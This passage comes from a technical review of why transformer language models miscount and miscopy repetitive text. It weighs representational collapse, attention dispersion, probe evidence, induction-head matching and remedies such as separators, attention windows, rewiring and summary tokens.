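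A curve can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line in the same space. If 100 counts lie evenly on a line of length 2, neighbours are 0.02 apart. Around a circle of the same width, they are 0.063 apart. Adding a second circle of that width, which the count goes around once every ten steps, increases the distance to 0.62. A model that counted this way could lose the hundreds and still get the last digit right, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did. However, Dai and Fan's test doesn't show how Gemini represents a count.

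To study miscounting, other researchers have fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict the count from a vector inside the model. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a probe of its last layer still predicted the right count in 85 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes fitted to shuffled counts were right only about 7% of the time.

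*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a similar result for repeated words. When asked to count ten consecutive repetitions of "apple", Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Yet probes could predict the count almost perfectly from most layers. Venkatesh traces the wrong answers to MLPs at about 85 to 93% of the network's depth. According to Venkatesh, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar pattern for counting characters.

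Venkatesh's evidence does not fully support the conclusion that the late MLP overwrites a correct count. When Venkatesh switched off this MLP in Llama-3.2-1B, some wrong answers changed from 8 to 16, but none became correct. Just before the MLP, the number the model was closest to outputting was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words. So although a probe could read the correct count, it was not yet in a form that the output layer could use.

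In a list of identical words, the count rises with the length of the prompt, so a probe may detect length instead of the count. Dai and Fan separated the two by mixing the counted item with others. In six open models, they could read the count and the total length independently. Yet on these mixed lists, the models' immediate answers were right only 10 to 48% of the time, at counts the models handled easily when all items were identical. This contradicts the prediction that identical items should be the hardest to count.

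Dai and Fan fitted probes to shorter sequences and applied them to longer ones, beyond the models' capacities. In an early layer, the predicted count still rose with the true count, though more slowly. In the last layer, it fell as the true count rose. No probe gave exact counts at these lengths. The final vectors of long sequences thus still changed with length, but they may have lost the exact count, as collapse predicts. A probe can also fail outside the range it was fitted on, even if the model retains the information in another form.

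### Which explanation fits which errors

Tokenisation might explain some counting errors, because a tokeniser may merge several repeated digits into one token or split one word into several. It can't explain Venkatesh's results, since every word in those lists was exactly one token. Ait Hou and colleagues compared common words with random strings that took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models counted the random strings better, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The random strings were also easier to tell apart, so the comparison shows only that more tokens don't necessarily make counting harder.

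How a list is written can still matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Across 16 models and 11 such formats, Dai and Fan found that the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within each model, so something else about the format must cause most of these differences.

Training seems to determine many of the specific wrong answers that models give. In tests by Ait Hou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B counted lists of 10 common words correctly every time, but it was right for only 5% of lists of 11 and usually gave an even number instead. Llama 3.1 70B tended to count too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few numbers in the middle of the range. A limit common to all softmax transformers would be unlikely to produce such different errors on the same short lists.

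The errors also changed during training, which makes training a plausible cause. Qwen's base models already had the bias toward even numbers, and instruction tuning strengthened it. Ait Hou and colleagues searched samples of OLMo's training data for the source of the numbers OLMo gives most often but didn't find it, and they can't say which texts or training steps produced the errors.

The probe results show that a model can also fail to use a count it has stored. These failures don't have one simple fix. Reversing and halving the output of a late MLP corrected 20 to 25% of the Qwen models' errors on odd-length lists, but only 5.5% of Gemma 2 27B's. When applied to all lists, the same change corrected 84 of Qwen2.5-32B's wrong answers but made 182 of its correct answers wrong.

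These experiments rule out collapse as the main cause of errors in short lists, but not in strings of hundreds of identical tokens, where the final vectors for neighbouring lengths may merge. A direct test would be to run the same model in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The model should count further in 32-bit if rounding sets the limit, but the extra precision should make little difference if the errors come from a learned habit or from a count the model represents but doesn't use.

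### Counting with written steps

Barbero and colleagues claim to prove that models remain unable to solve such tasks even when they reason step by step. Their theorem does apply to every prediction, including those that follow written reasoning. But the corollary about counting compares two prompts that differ only by a repeated token. Once the model has written different intermediate totals for the two prompts, the sequences also differ in those totals, and the final answer can depend on the last one.

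The difficulty then shifts to the intermediate steps. Suppose a model divides a string of 1s into groups of five and adds up the groups. It has to track which 1s it has already covered and whether any remain, but nothing distinguishes the 1s from each other. Dai and Fan argue that written notes help only if the model can link each note to a place in the prompt, which is possible with a numbered list of different fruits but not with a string of identical letters.

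Their measurements support this distinction. They compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. The table gives the capacities of five Claude models.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
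| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |

Among the open models that Dai and Fan examined closely, reasoning raised the counting capacity of two by 64% and 113%, left two unchanged and lowered one by 40%. The model that got worse counted in groups, repeated its counts and ran out of tokens. In the main test, sixteen models used up their token budget, and quadrupling it raised their capacity by a median of only about 12 items.

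Reasoning helped much more in a task where models could write down their progress as they followed four objects through a series of swaps. It increased the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could follow, with a median improvement of 4.6 times. Counting capacity in this comparison rose by only 7%.

The claim that reasoning can't remove the limit is therefore too strong mathematically, as the proof by Schnabel and colleagues about written steps also shows. But their proof assumes exact information about positions, which is hard to obtain when the items are identical. In that case, the claim describes the typical result well.

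Yehudai and colleagues recommend leaving counting to external tools such as code, which Dai and Fan switched off in their counting tests. A program can count a string of any practical length exactly. However, Barbero and colleagues point out that the model may first have to copy the string into the tool's input, and it can also make errors when copying long strings.

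## Copying: what the theory predicts and what models do

Barbero and colleagues also use their theory to explain language models' copying errors, but many of these errors have a simpler cause. Models often locate the next token to copy by matching recent tokens against earlier ones, which fails in repetitive text even when the final vectors stay far apart.

### Gemini 1.5 and the odd digit

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 long strings of ones with a single 0 at one end. They asked for the last digit when the 0 came last (1…10) and the first digit when it came first (01…1), so the right answer was always 0. They avoided asking for, say, the 57th digit, because most leading models have no direct information about absolute positions. In the main prompt, the question came after the string.

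Gemini found the first digit much more easily than the last. When asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" at only about 300 digits. It did much better with the hint "It's not necessarily a 1, check carefully", and alternating ones and zeros also seemed to help. In a separate test, Barbero and colleagues put the question before the string and varied the order of the question and the instruction about the answer's format. The order affected accuracy, but Gemini eventually failed with both versions.

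The collapse theorem doesn't cover this task directly, because the model has to distinguish strings that end in different digits. But in the main prompt, the same question follows both strings, so the residual connection no longer keeps the final vectors apart. Dispersion then makes these vectors converge as the string grows. This version of the result doesn't need the theorem's condition on positional encodings, because both prompts have the same length.

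Such a limit does not necessarily cause errors at 300 digits. A head with the average score spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B can give at most about half of its attention weight to one token among 300. If Gemini's heads are similar, they could have picked out the 0.

### What the hint shows

The effect of the hint suggests that the model still had the information it needed. If the hint came after the string, as the question did, it couldn't change the string's stored keys and values, so the improvement must have come from what later positions retrieved from them. On this interpretation, attention gave too little weight to the one position that mattered.

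Barbero and colleagues see no conflict with their theory. In their sensitivity bound, a token's influence depends on the attention weights along its causal paths, and rewording the prompt changes those weights. This is a fair reply, but the bound takes the weights as given and would be equally consistent with the hint making no difference, so it doesn't predict that hints help.

The hint may also have changed the answer without improving the selection. Its wording makes 0 a more likely answer, and 0 was right in every such prompt. A model that had lost the last digit could therefore have improved by guessing 0. Giving the same hint with strings that end in 1 would have distinguished the two possibilities.

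The result for alternating digits has a similar problem. Barbero and colleagues attribute the improvement to the final elements now also occurring earlier in the string, where they have more causal paths. But the earlier zeros carry no information about which digit comes last. A model that guesses from the overall mix of digits would also do better, because zeros now make up half of the string.

The first digit's advantage fits the bound better. Suppose five tokens come before a 300-digit string and twenty come after it. With two layers of uniform attention and no residual connections, the first digit has about 60 times as much influence on the final vector as the last digit.

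### How transformers copy text

To copy a text, a model has to find the right source token at every step. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) describes a circuit of two attention heads that does this. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token with this stored information, attends to the position where the two match, and copies the token at that position. If the input contains "blue fish" and the copy has reached "blue", the induction head attends to "fish".

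When Veitsman and colleagues switched off the induction heads, forward copying broke down. Switching off the heads that retrieve the token before a match had a negligible effect on it. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models they tested were also better at returning the token to the right of a given token than the one to its left. This asymmetry could explain the Gemini result without reference to causal paths, because in the main prompt the first digit comes right after a colon and the last digit comes right before a full stop. Veitsman and colleagues didn't test Gemini, so this is a conjecture.

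The last copied token is often not enough to determine which token comes next. Suppose the input is "dogdig", with one token per letter, and the model has copied "dogd". The letter "d" occurs twice in the input, before "o" and before "i", but "gd" occurs only once, before "i". In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) construct a two-layer transformer that uses the last $n$ tokens. The first layer turns each group of $n$ consecutive tokens into a code. The second attends to the place in the input whose code matches that of the last $n$ tokens, and outputs the token that follows.

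The construction copies a string perfectly if no group of $n$ tokens occurs in it twice. In a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ symbols, the probability of such a repeat is less than

$$\frac{L^2}{D^n}.$$

For 1,000 random letters and $n = 7$, this limit is about 0.01%. Binary strings repeat much sooner, so for 1,000 random zeros and ones, $n$ has to reach 27 before the limit falls below 1%.

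Jelassi and colleagues compare transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which, like recurrent networks, have a state of fixed size. Such a model has to store the whole string before it starts to copy. If its state has fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits, it miscopies more than half of random strings. A transformer avoids this limit because of its KV cache.

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba failed on strings only slightly longer, while the transformers got worse gradually as length increased. The best transformer used Hard-ALiBi, a positional encoding that restricts some heads to a few recent tokens,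 and copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. The transformer with rotary encoding did much worse on long strings than those with ALiBi or no positional encoding.

The difference also appeared in pretrained models. The smallest Pythia transformer, with 410 million parameters, copied web text far better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models generally predict text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. Limited capacity doesn't fully explain the gap, since the large Mamba models had states large enough to store the text. The order of the prompt also mattered. When a short search key came before the string instead of after it, the fixed-state models did as well as the best transformer at finding what followed the key, because they could ignore everything that didn't match.

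### Why long runs defeat the matching

Suppose a model copies by finding where its last five tokens occur in the input, and it has to copy 300 ones followed by a 0. After it has written 300 ones, the next token should be 0. But five ones in a row occur at 296 places in the input, and 295 of them are followed by another 1. A head that attends equally to all these places gives the 0 a share of 0.3%, so the model writes another 1. It would make the same error after only seven ones, where two of the three matching places are followed by a 1.

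This failure would occur even with unlimited precision and no collapse. The head perfectly separates matching places from all others, but the matching places have different continuations. The last five tokens don't show how many ones the model has already written, and finding the end of the run requires a context as long as the run. Trained models can copy runs of seven ones, so they must use longer contexts or some information about position.

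The collapse theorem also predicts errors at the end of a long run. After 299 copied ones the next token should be 1, and after 300 it should be 0. The two texts differ only by one extra copy of the last token, which is the case the theorem covers. Errors at the end of a long run therefore can't show which explanation is right.

Random strings with a planted duplicate are more informative, because the theorem makes no prediction about them. Jelassi and colleagues replaced one group of letters in each string with a copy of another group from the same string. Their Hard-ALiBi transformer's accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four letters but started to drop at five. A simple program that matches five letters had similar accuracy. The transformer had thus learned to match about five letters and failed where that method is ambiguous.

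Another possible test is to add a comma after every third digit, which kept the vectors apart in Gemma 7B. The text "111,111,111," still repeats every four characters, so a five-token match would remain ambiguous. If the commas made copying much more accurate, that would favour collapse as the explanation.

### Repeated tokens that resemble a first token

Some models, when asked to repeat a single word many times, eventually produce unrelated text. Yona and colleagues explain this error with their theorem that, as a run of one repeated token gets longer, the vector at its last position approaches the vector of that token alone. In their account, the error arises because the model starts to process the repeated tokens as if each were the first token of a text, not because two prompts become indistinguishable.

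The first token usually becomes an attention sink, receiving a large share of attention whatever its meaning. Yona and colleagues traced how this happens in LLaMA-2. In the first layer, tokens attend mainly to other tokens, but the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output is clearly different from the others. A few neurons in an early MLP respond to this difference and make the token's vector much longer. Later layers then attend heavily to it.

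In a long run of the word "the", a token that attends to the other copies gets almost the same result as one that attends only to itself. Its attention output therefore activates the same neurons, and the repeated tokens also attract far too much attention.

Several observations support this account. In LLaMA-2, the vectors of repeated words grew with each repetition until they were about as long as the start token's. Switching off the neurons made the vectors of both the start token and the repeated tokens much shorter. Yona and colleagues also fixed one neuron's activity at its ordinary level. They report that this prevented the drift in their example prompts and changed the scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points.

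The effect took 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words, including "dust", didn't produce it in LLaMA-2, and the first layer worked this way only in LLaMA-2. These differences suggest a learned mechanism more than a general limit of softmax attention. The mechanism probably doesn't explain Gemini's errors on the last digit. Those errors began at about 300 digits, below all four thresholds, and Gemini produced a wrong digit instead of unrelated text.

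### Copying in models of 2025 and 2026

Pretrained models copy short strings well even when tokens repeat. Veitsman and colleagues found near-perfect forward copying in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 for strings of up to 50 letters and digits. The models made errors when copying paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised Lorem ipsum, a meaningless imitation of Latin. Almost all of the errors began at ambiguous tokens, which are followed by different tokens in different parts of the text. Induction heads would fail at the same places, though the strength of this evidence depends on how common ambiguous tokens were. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

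Fine-tuning didn't remove the difficulty. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of up to 200. It copied the longer strings perfectly when every token was different, but made errors when tokens repeated. Theoretical work on which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs had predicted this difference. The proof covers models with absolute positional encodings or none, and only experiments support extending the result to rotary encoding.

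In one task in *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), models had to reproduce a series of repeated words, and they performed worse as inputs grew longer. The study covered 18 models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, according to The Decoder. The researchers work for Chroma, which benefits from such findings because it sells a database for supplying models with outside information.

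A decline in accuracy with length is hard to interpret in a copying task, because a longer input also requires a longer output. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 99.9%, it gets 82% of 200-token strings entirely right, but only 37% of 1,000-token strings and 2% of 4,000-token strings. Accuracy on whole strings can therefore fall sharply even if the model is no less accurate on each token.

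The same caution applies to part of the evidence from Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings with lengths from 128 to about 4,000, made of two symbols that the models' tokenisers keep separate. Some strings consisted mostly of one symbol. Others had a nested structure, built by repeatedly joining two copies of a string with a random symbol between them. All three models made many errors, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer strings. They also made errors when turning 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list.

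Wen and colleagues also varied the amount of repetition while keeping the string length at 1,000. They repeated a short block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipped some symbols at random. The fewer symbols they flipped, the less often the models copied the string correctly. Output length can't explain this result, but either context matching or collapse might. Wen and colleagues favour a mixture of matching and unreliable use of position.

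Copying by position is hard because the distance to the source token depends on the length of the string. With a three-token separator between the string and its copy, the next source token is 12 positions back for a string of 10 tokens and 502 positions back for a string of 500. Rotary encoding makes it easy to attend at a fixed distance, but not at one that varies between prompts. Wen and colleagues prove that no single-layer transformer with rotary encoding can copy all binary strings of up to five symbols. Two-layer transformers can copy strings up to a length that increases with the size of their parameters. The copying errors of large models are therefore probably due to what they learn in training rather than to a limit of the architecture.

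Small transformers showed signs of both methods. Wen and colleagues trained some only on random strings. These models copied random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings made up mostly of one symbol, where matching is less reliable. In another model, some first-layer heads attended to the separators, which can serve as reference points for position, while others attended to tokens at a fixed distance, as in context matching. When this model failed on a string of 100 symbols, its last head attended to the correct source tokens but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

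Wen and colleagues then changed only the positional encoding and kept softmax attention. Their encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column number and starts a new row after every line break. If the copy begins on a new line, each source token is the same number of columns from the position where it is copied, whatever the string's length. After training on strings of up to 100 symbols, one-layer models copied strings up to about 1,000 times as long without error, and 12-layer models did so for strings up to 100 times as long. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters and the new encoding also copied the nested strings almost perfectly after fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, which uses standard rotary encoding, still made errors after fine-tuning on the same data.

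These results make dispersion an unlikely cause of copying errors at a few thousand tokens, since softmax attention could still pick out the right symbol among about 100,000. They don't contradict the collapse theorem, because the column signal doesn't have to fade with distance. But the small models had learned only this one task, and the method depends on line breaks. When Wen and colleagues used another symbol to separate the string from its copy, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage on long strings.

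## Remedies that change the prompt or the routes between tokens

Length-scaled and sparse softmax change how a position divides its attention, and 2D-RoPE changes the positional signal. Other remedies leave both unchanged and either add tokens to the prompt or change the routes that information takes between tokens.

### Separators in repetitive text

Barbero and colleagues suggest breaking up long runs of one token with other tokens. When Gemma 7B had to copy long strings of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the last-layer vectors well apart.

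This result doesn't contradict the collapse theorem, which allows any text before the repeated token. Commas do slow the convergence, as the uniform-attention example shows. Suppose a prompt contains ten other tokens, 1,000 ones and 333 commas, and each comma has the value 0. One more 1 then changes the attention output by

$$\frac{343}{1343 \cdot 1344} \approx 0.00019,$$

about 19 times as much as without the commas. The average value is now 0.74 instead of 0.99, so another 1 differs more from it. But the change still shrinks roughly as $1/n$, and 0.00019 is already far below the bf16 spacing of 0.004 for numbers of this size.

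Heads that attend to the previous token probably matter more, and Gemma 7B has at least one. From the last digit, such a head attends to a comma if the string ends in "111,1" and to a 1 if it ends in "111,11", so its two outputs differ clearly as long as its attention stays sharp. Without commas, it attends to a 1 in both cases.

This signal shows only where in a group of three the string ends. If two strings end in complete groups, one with 100 groups and the other with 101, they have the same tokens at the same distances from the last position until the shorter string runs out. In the first attention layer, the outputs at that position can therefore differ only because of the question before the string and the four extra tokens, whose combined weight shrinks as the strings grow. This holds for rotary encoding too. Regular commas should thus help a model distinguish 300 ones from 301, but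 not 300 from 303 once the strings are long enough. Numbering the groups would avoid the problem, because no two groups would look the same.

The evidence for commas comes from measuring distances between vectors, not from testing whether models copy more accurately. The choice of separator can also matter for reasons unrelated to collapse. In Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 counted much further with commas than with section signs, although both symbols break up the run. Adding a comma after every third digit makes a string a third longer, and a program has to insert the commas because a model that miscounts digits may also misplace them.

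### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

The first token of a prompt usually becomes an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that these sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing, in which attention makes the vectors at different positions too similar.

In the sensitivity bound, an attention sink reduces the weight of every other token. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, all the others share the remaining 20%. A path with three such attention steps between ordinary tokens keeps $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the weight it would have without the sink. The residual connections still carry each token's own vector forward.

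A sink can also let a head do almost nothing. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In the example sentence, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest. The head therefore makes a large update after an apostrophe and a very small one everywhere else.

To test how the start token affects mixing, the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the vectors moved at every position and layer. When they removed the start token, the change spread much more strongly and attention became less concentrated on single tokens.

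However, removing the start token may have damaged the model in other ways. The same paper reports that removing it from language models with 120 million parameters, which had always had it in first place during training, reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This increase in loss is roughly equivalent to going from choosing among 15 equally likely tokens to choosing among 1,900. If Gemma 7B reacts similarly, the perturbation test compares a working model with a nearly useless one, so it can't isolate what the sink does.

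The over-mixing account correctly predicts stronger sinks in models with more layers and in models trained on longer texts. Small models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the training length rose towards 2,048 tokens. The table shows the share of heads in the Llama 3.1 models that, on average, gave more than 80% of their attention to the first token.

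| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The paper's introduction describes the last figure as the share of attention that goes to the start token, but the measure counts heads.

A simpler account also fits these trends. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must still put its attention somewhere when no token is relevant to its function, and the first token is visible from every position. Larger models may have more specialised heads, which would be in this situation more often. The apostrophe head fits this explanation and the one about mixing equally well.

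Other work explains how networks form attention sinks, but not why training favours them. Sun and colleagues trace sinks to extremely large activations, and Yona and colleagues found neurons in LLaMA-2 that make the first token's vector much longer. Lee and Clark relate sinks to the causal mask's bias towards early positions. But that bias is in the total influence a token gains over many layers, and it arises even with uniform attention, where no head has a sink.

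The small models provide some evidence that sinks are not necessary. In three of them, tokens could attend only within their own document, apart from a shared start token in one case. The share of heads with a sink was 28%, 83% and 91%, but all three models had a loss of 2.67, so having more heads with sinks did not improve predictions at this size. Sinks may matter more in deeper networks, which mix information more often.

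Even if sinks do slow mixing, they can't separate the two prompts in the collapse theorem. Both prompts end in the same token, so their last positions start from the same vector, and a head that attends only to the first token adds the same update to both. Sinks also reduce sensitivity, and Barbero and colleagues treated low sensitivity as the problem in 2024. Lower sensitivity helps when "best" replaces "greatest" but hurts when one digit of a code number changes. A sink is therefore most useful in a head that can shift its attention to a relevant token as soon as one appears.

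### Local attention windows

A more drastic way to limit mixing is to let each position attend only to the most recent tokens. With a window of $w$ tokens, including the position itself, the softmax covers at most $w$ terms. In a window of 1,024 tokens, a token that scores 5 points above the others gets 13% of the weight, however long the prompt is. With full attention over a million tokens, it would get 0.015%.

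Windows also save computation. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, a window of 4,096 cuts the number of query-key pairs to about a sixteenth. Lee and Clark note that most designs with restricted attention aim to save computation, not to improve the routes for information. A window can't simply be added to a trained model, because it hides the first token from later positions. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports Xiao and colleagues' finding that models keep their performance only if the sink tokens remain visible.

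Information from outside the window has to travel through the positions in between, at most $w-1$ tokens per layer. To reach the last position from $d$ tokens back, it needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{d}{w-1} \right\rceil$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table gives the number of layers needed for the first token of a prompt to reach the last position.

| Tokens in the prompt | Window of 1,024 | Window of 4,096 |
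|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 128,000 | 126 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 978 | 245 |

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* distinguishes over-squashing from under-reaching, the graph-network term for having too few layers. A model with enough layers can still lose a token's signal on the way to the last position. Suppose a three-layer network has an attention window of 1,024 tokens, and a token is 3,069 positions before the last one. Only one path connects the two, and with uniform attention and no residual connections, the token's influence on the last position is $1/1024^3$, or about one billionth. With a single layer of full attention, it would be 1/3,070.

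Extra layers add paths, but most don't reach the most distant tokens. If attention is uniform and the residual connection carries half the weight, a path moves back by about a quarter of the window per layer on average. In a network with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, influence is therefore centred about 33,000 tokens back. The first of 128,000 tokens can reach the last position but has almost no effect on it.

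A trained model could do better by passing on one selected item at full strength from step to step. The causal mask makes this difficult when the question comes at the end, because the positions in between can't use the question to choose the item. Their fixed-size vectors have to carry everything that might be needed later. The same is true of the inner nodes in Alon and Yahav's tree-matching task.

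Windowed attention makes the collapse exact for long runs of one token. In a network with ten layers and a window of 1,024, the final vector depends on only the last 10,231 tokens. If these are all ones and the positional encoding is relative, every longer run produces the same final vector, and higher precision can't distinguish the runs. Under full attention, the final vectors for two such runs would only be very close.

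Combining windowed attention with full attention avoids the worst of both problems. A single layer of full attention again puts every token one step from the last position, though dispersion also returns in that layer. Hard-ALiBi, the encoding in Jelassi and colleagues' best copying model, combines the two kinds of attention.

### Runway-aware rewiring

Lee and Clark keep all routes open and change their weights. Their argument starts from the runway, the indirect paths between two tokens. If these paths have added the same component to the vectors of all earlier tokens, that component shifts every attention score at a given position by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax weights. But the component passes through the weighted average in full, because the weights sum to 1. For example, if two tokens have the values 1 and 5 and equal weights, the output is 3. If both values rise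 by 10, the output also rises by 10, to 13, and it would do so whatever the weights were. Lee and Clark argue that redundant information can build up in this way from layer to layer without changing the attention weights.

Their remedy compares each earlier token with the token just before the current position. For position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, the new attention weight is

$$\hat\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,(1-r_{ij})}{\sum_{w \le i}\alpha_{iw}\,(1-r_{iw})}, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-v_{i-1}\cdot v_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}.$$

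The vectors $v$ are the value vectors of one of the layer's ordinary heads, so the method needs no new parameters. The preceding token serves as a summary of what has already accumulated, and tokens that resemble it lose weight. If two tokens start with equal weights and the comparison gives 2 for one and −2 for the other, their shares become 12% and 88%. Lee and Clark set $r$ to zero for the current token, the preceding token and the first token.

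The theory only partly supports this design. The new weights also sum to 1, so a shared component still passes through them in full. Lee and Clark's proof covers only attention, and they acknowledge that normalisation and MLPs complicate the analysis. The proof also doesn't show that the shared component is useless.

Rewiring affects the collapse theorem, though Lee and Clark don't claim this. Suppose a long text ends in "cat dog" and a second text adds another "dog". The last position compares earlier tokens with the preceding token, which is "cat" in the first text and "dog" in the second. It can therefore weight the whole earlier text differently, and the two sets of weights need not converge. In a long run of ones, the preceding token is a 1 in both cases, so the proof still holds. Dispersion also remains, because rewiring is equivalent to adding $\log(1-r_{ij})$ to each score, and this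 term is bounded.

Lee and Clark trained standard and rewired models of 50 to 750 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. At this length, rewiring lowered the loss only slightly, from 3.255 to 3.238 for a model with about 120 million parameters and from 2.905 to 2.894 for the largest one.

The difference was much greater on prompts longer than those in training. In one test, the model had to find a five-digit number hidden in ordinary text. On 1,280-token prompts, the rewired model with 450 million parameters succeeded more than 60% of the time and the standard model less than 20%. On 1,216-token prompts, the standard model's accuracy followed the familiar U-shape, dipping when the number was in the middle of the prompt. The rewired model had no such dip and was more accurate at every position.

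Rewiring extended the usable length by only about 5%, since the rewired model did about as well at 1,280 tokens as the standard model did at 1,216. Dispersion can't explain the standard model's sudden failure, because going from 1,024 tokens to 1,280 raises the score gap that a token needs for a given weight by only 0.22 points. A more likely cause is that the longer inputs included distances between tokens that never occurred in training.

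Rewiring may help with unfamiliar distances simply by reducing attention to distant tokens, which lost the most weight on average. To rule this out, Lee and Clark compared it with ALiBi's distance penalty. For the largest model, the loss was 2.894 with rewiring and 2.917 with ALiBi. For the smaller one, it was 3.195 with rewiring and 3.280 with ALiBi, though they report 3.238 for the same rewired model in another comparison. The comparison with ALiBi doesn't include the hidden-number test, where a distance penalty might have helped the most. Lee and Clark also describe two closely related methods, the Forgetting Transformer and selective attention, but use neither as a baseline.

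On PG-19, a collection of whole books, the rewired model's advantage grew from 0.03 at the training length to 0.27 at four times that length. Both models got much worse over that range, from about 4.3 to about 7. Lee and Clark label these figures perplexity in the results table but discuss them as losses. Rewiring also raised scores on four of five reasoning tests, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. On two of these four, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, both models scored near chance.

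The extra comparison slowed training by 31% and text generation by 10%, and increased memory use during generation by 14%. In the time the rewired model took to train on 20 billion tokens, the standard model could have trained on 29 billion. Lee and Clark say that the small gains at the training length may not justify this overhead. They suggest that a more specialised implementation, or rewiring only some layers, could reduce it.

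### Pause tokens and summary tokens

Extra tokens give the model more positions where it can gather information before it answers. The simplest is a pause token, a placeholder without content that follows the question. With 20 pause tokens, each one can attend to the whole prompt, and the last position can then attend to all 20.

Unlike written reasoning, pause tokens feed no intermediate result back into the input. The model processes them in parallel, so they add width to the computation but no sequential steps. The collapse theorem still applies for any fixed number of them, because both prompts then end with the same tokens. Pause tokens could help when one vector can't hold everything a task requires, since different pause positions could collect different parts of the prompt. A model would probably need training with pause tokens to learn to use them this way.

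Summary tokens can give earlier sentences access to information from later ones, which the causal mask otherwise prevents. This restriction is a disadvantage when a model has to represent a whole text in one vector for a search engine. Hierarchical Token Prepending, by Ding and colleagues, gets around it without any training. The method puts a placeholder before every sentence and a block of placeholders, one per sentence, at the start of the text. Between layers, it copies the vector of each sentence's last token to the placeholder before that sentence, and from there to the block at the start. Every word can then attend to a summary of every sentence, including later ones.

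This lets later tokens affect earlier positions, which the collapse proof assumes is impossible. It also makes the method a poor fit for generating text, because each new sentence would alter the vectors at earlier positions and the model could no longer rely on its stored keys and values. Embeddings avoid this problem because the text is complete from the start.

Ding and colleagues also replace the final vector with the mean of the vectors at all positions. Their argument that the mean is less prone to over-squashing rests on a version of the sensitivity bound, in which the limits for token $i$ are

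$$K A_{ni} \ \text{ for the final vector}, \qquad \frac{K}{n}\sum_j A_{ji} \ \text{ for the mean},$$

where $K$ is a constant and the matrix $A$ combines attention and residual connections over all layers. But every row of $A$ sums to 1, so the limits for all input tokens add up to $K$ in both cases. Taking the mean distributes the possible sensitivity differently and doesn't increase the total.

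The table shows average scores on seven search datasets, calculated from Ding and colleagues' results. A score of 100 means the relevant documents come first, in the best possible order.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vector | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Mean of all positions | 20.3 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Text given twice, mean of the second copy | 21.1 | 20.3 | 13.7 |
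| One summary token for the whole text, mean | 19.8 | 24.5 | 11.3 |
| One summary token, one-word prompt, final vector | 7.8 | 27.4 | 10.4 |
| Hierarchical summary tokens, mean | 24.8 | 25.9 | 14.6 |

Most of the improvement over the plain final vector comes from taking the mean. Hierarchical summary tokens add another 2 to 6 points, but part of this gain may come from reading the vectors from an earlier layer, chosen on separate search datasets.

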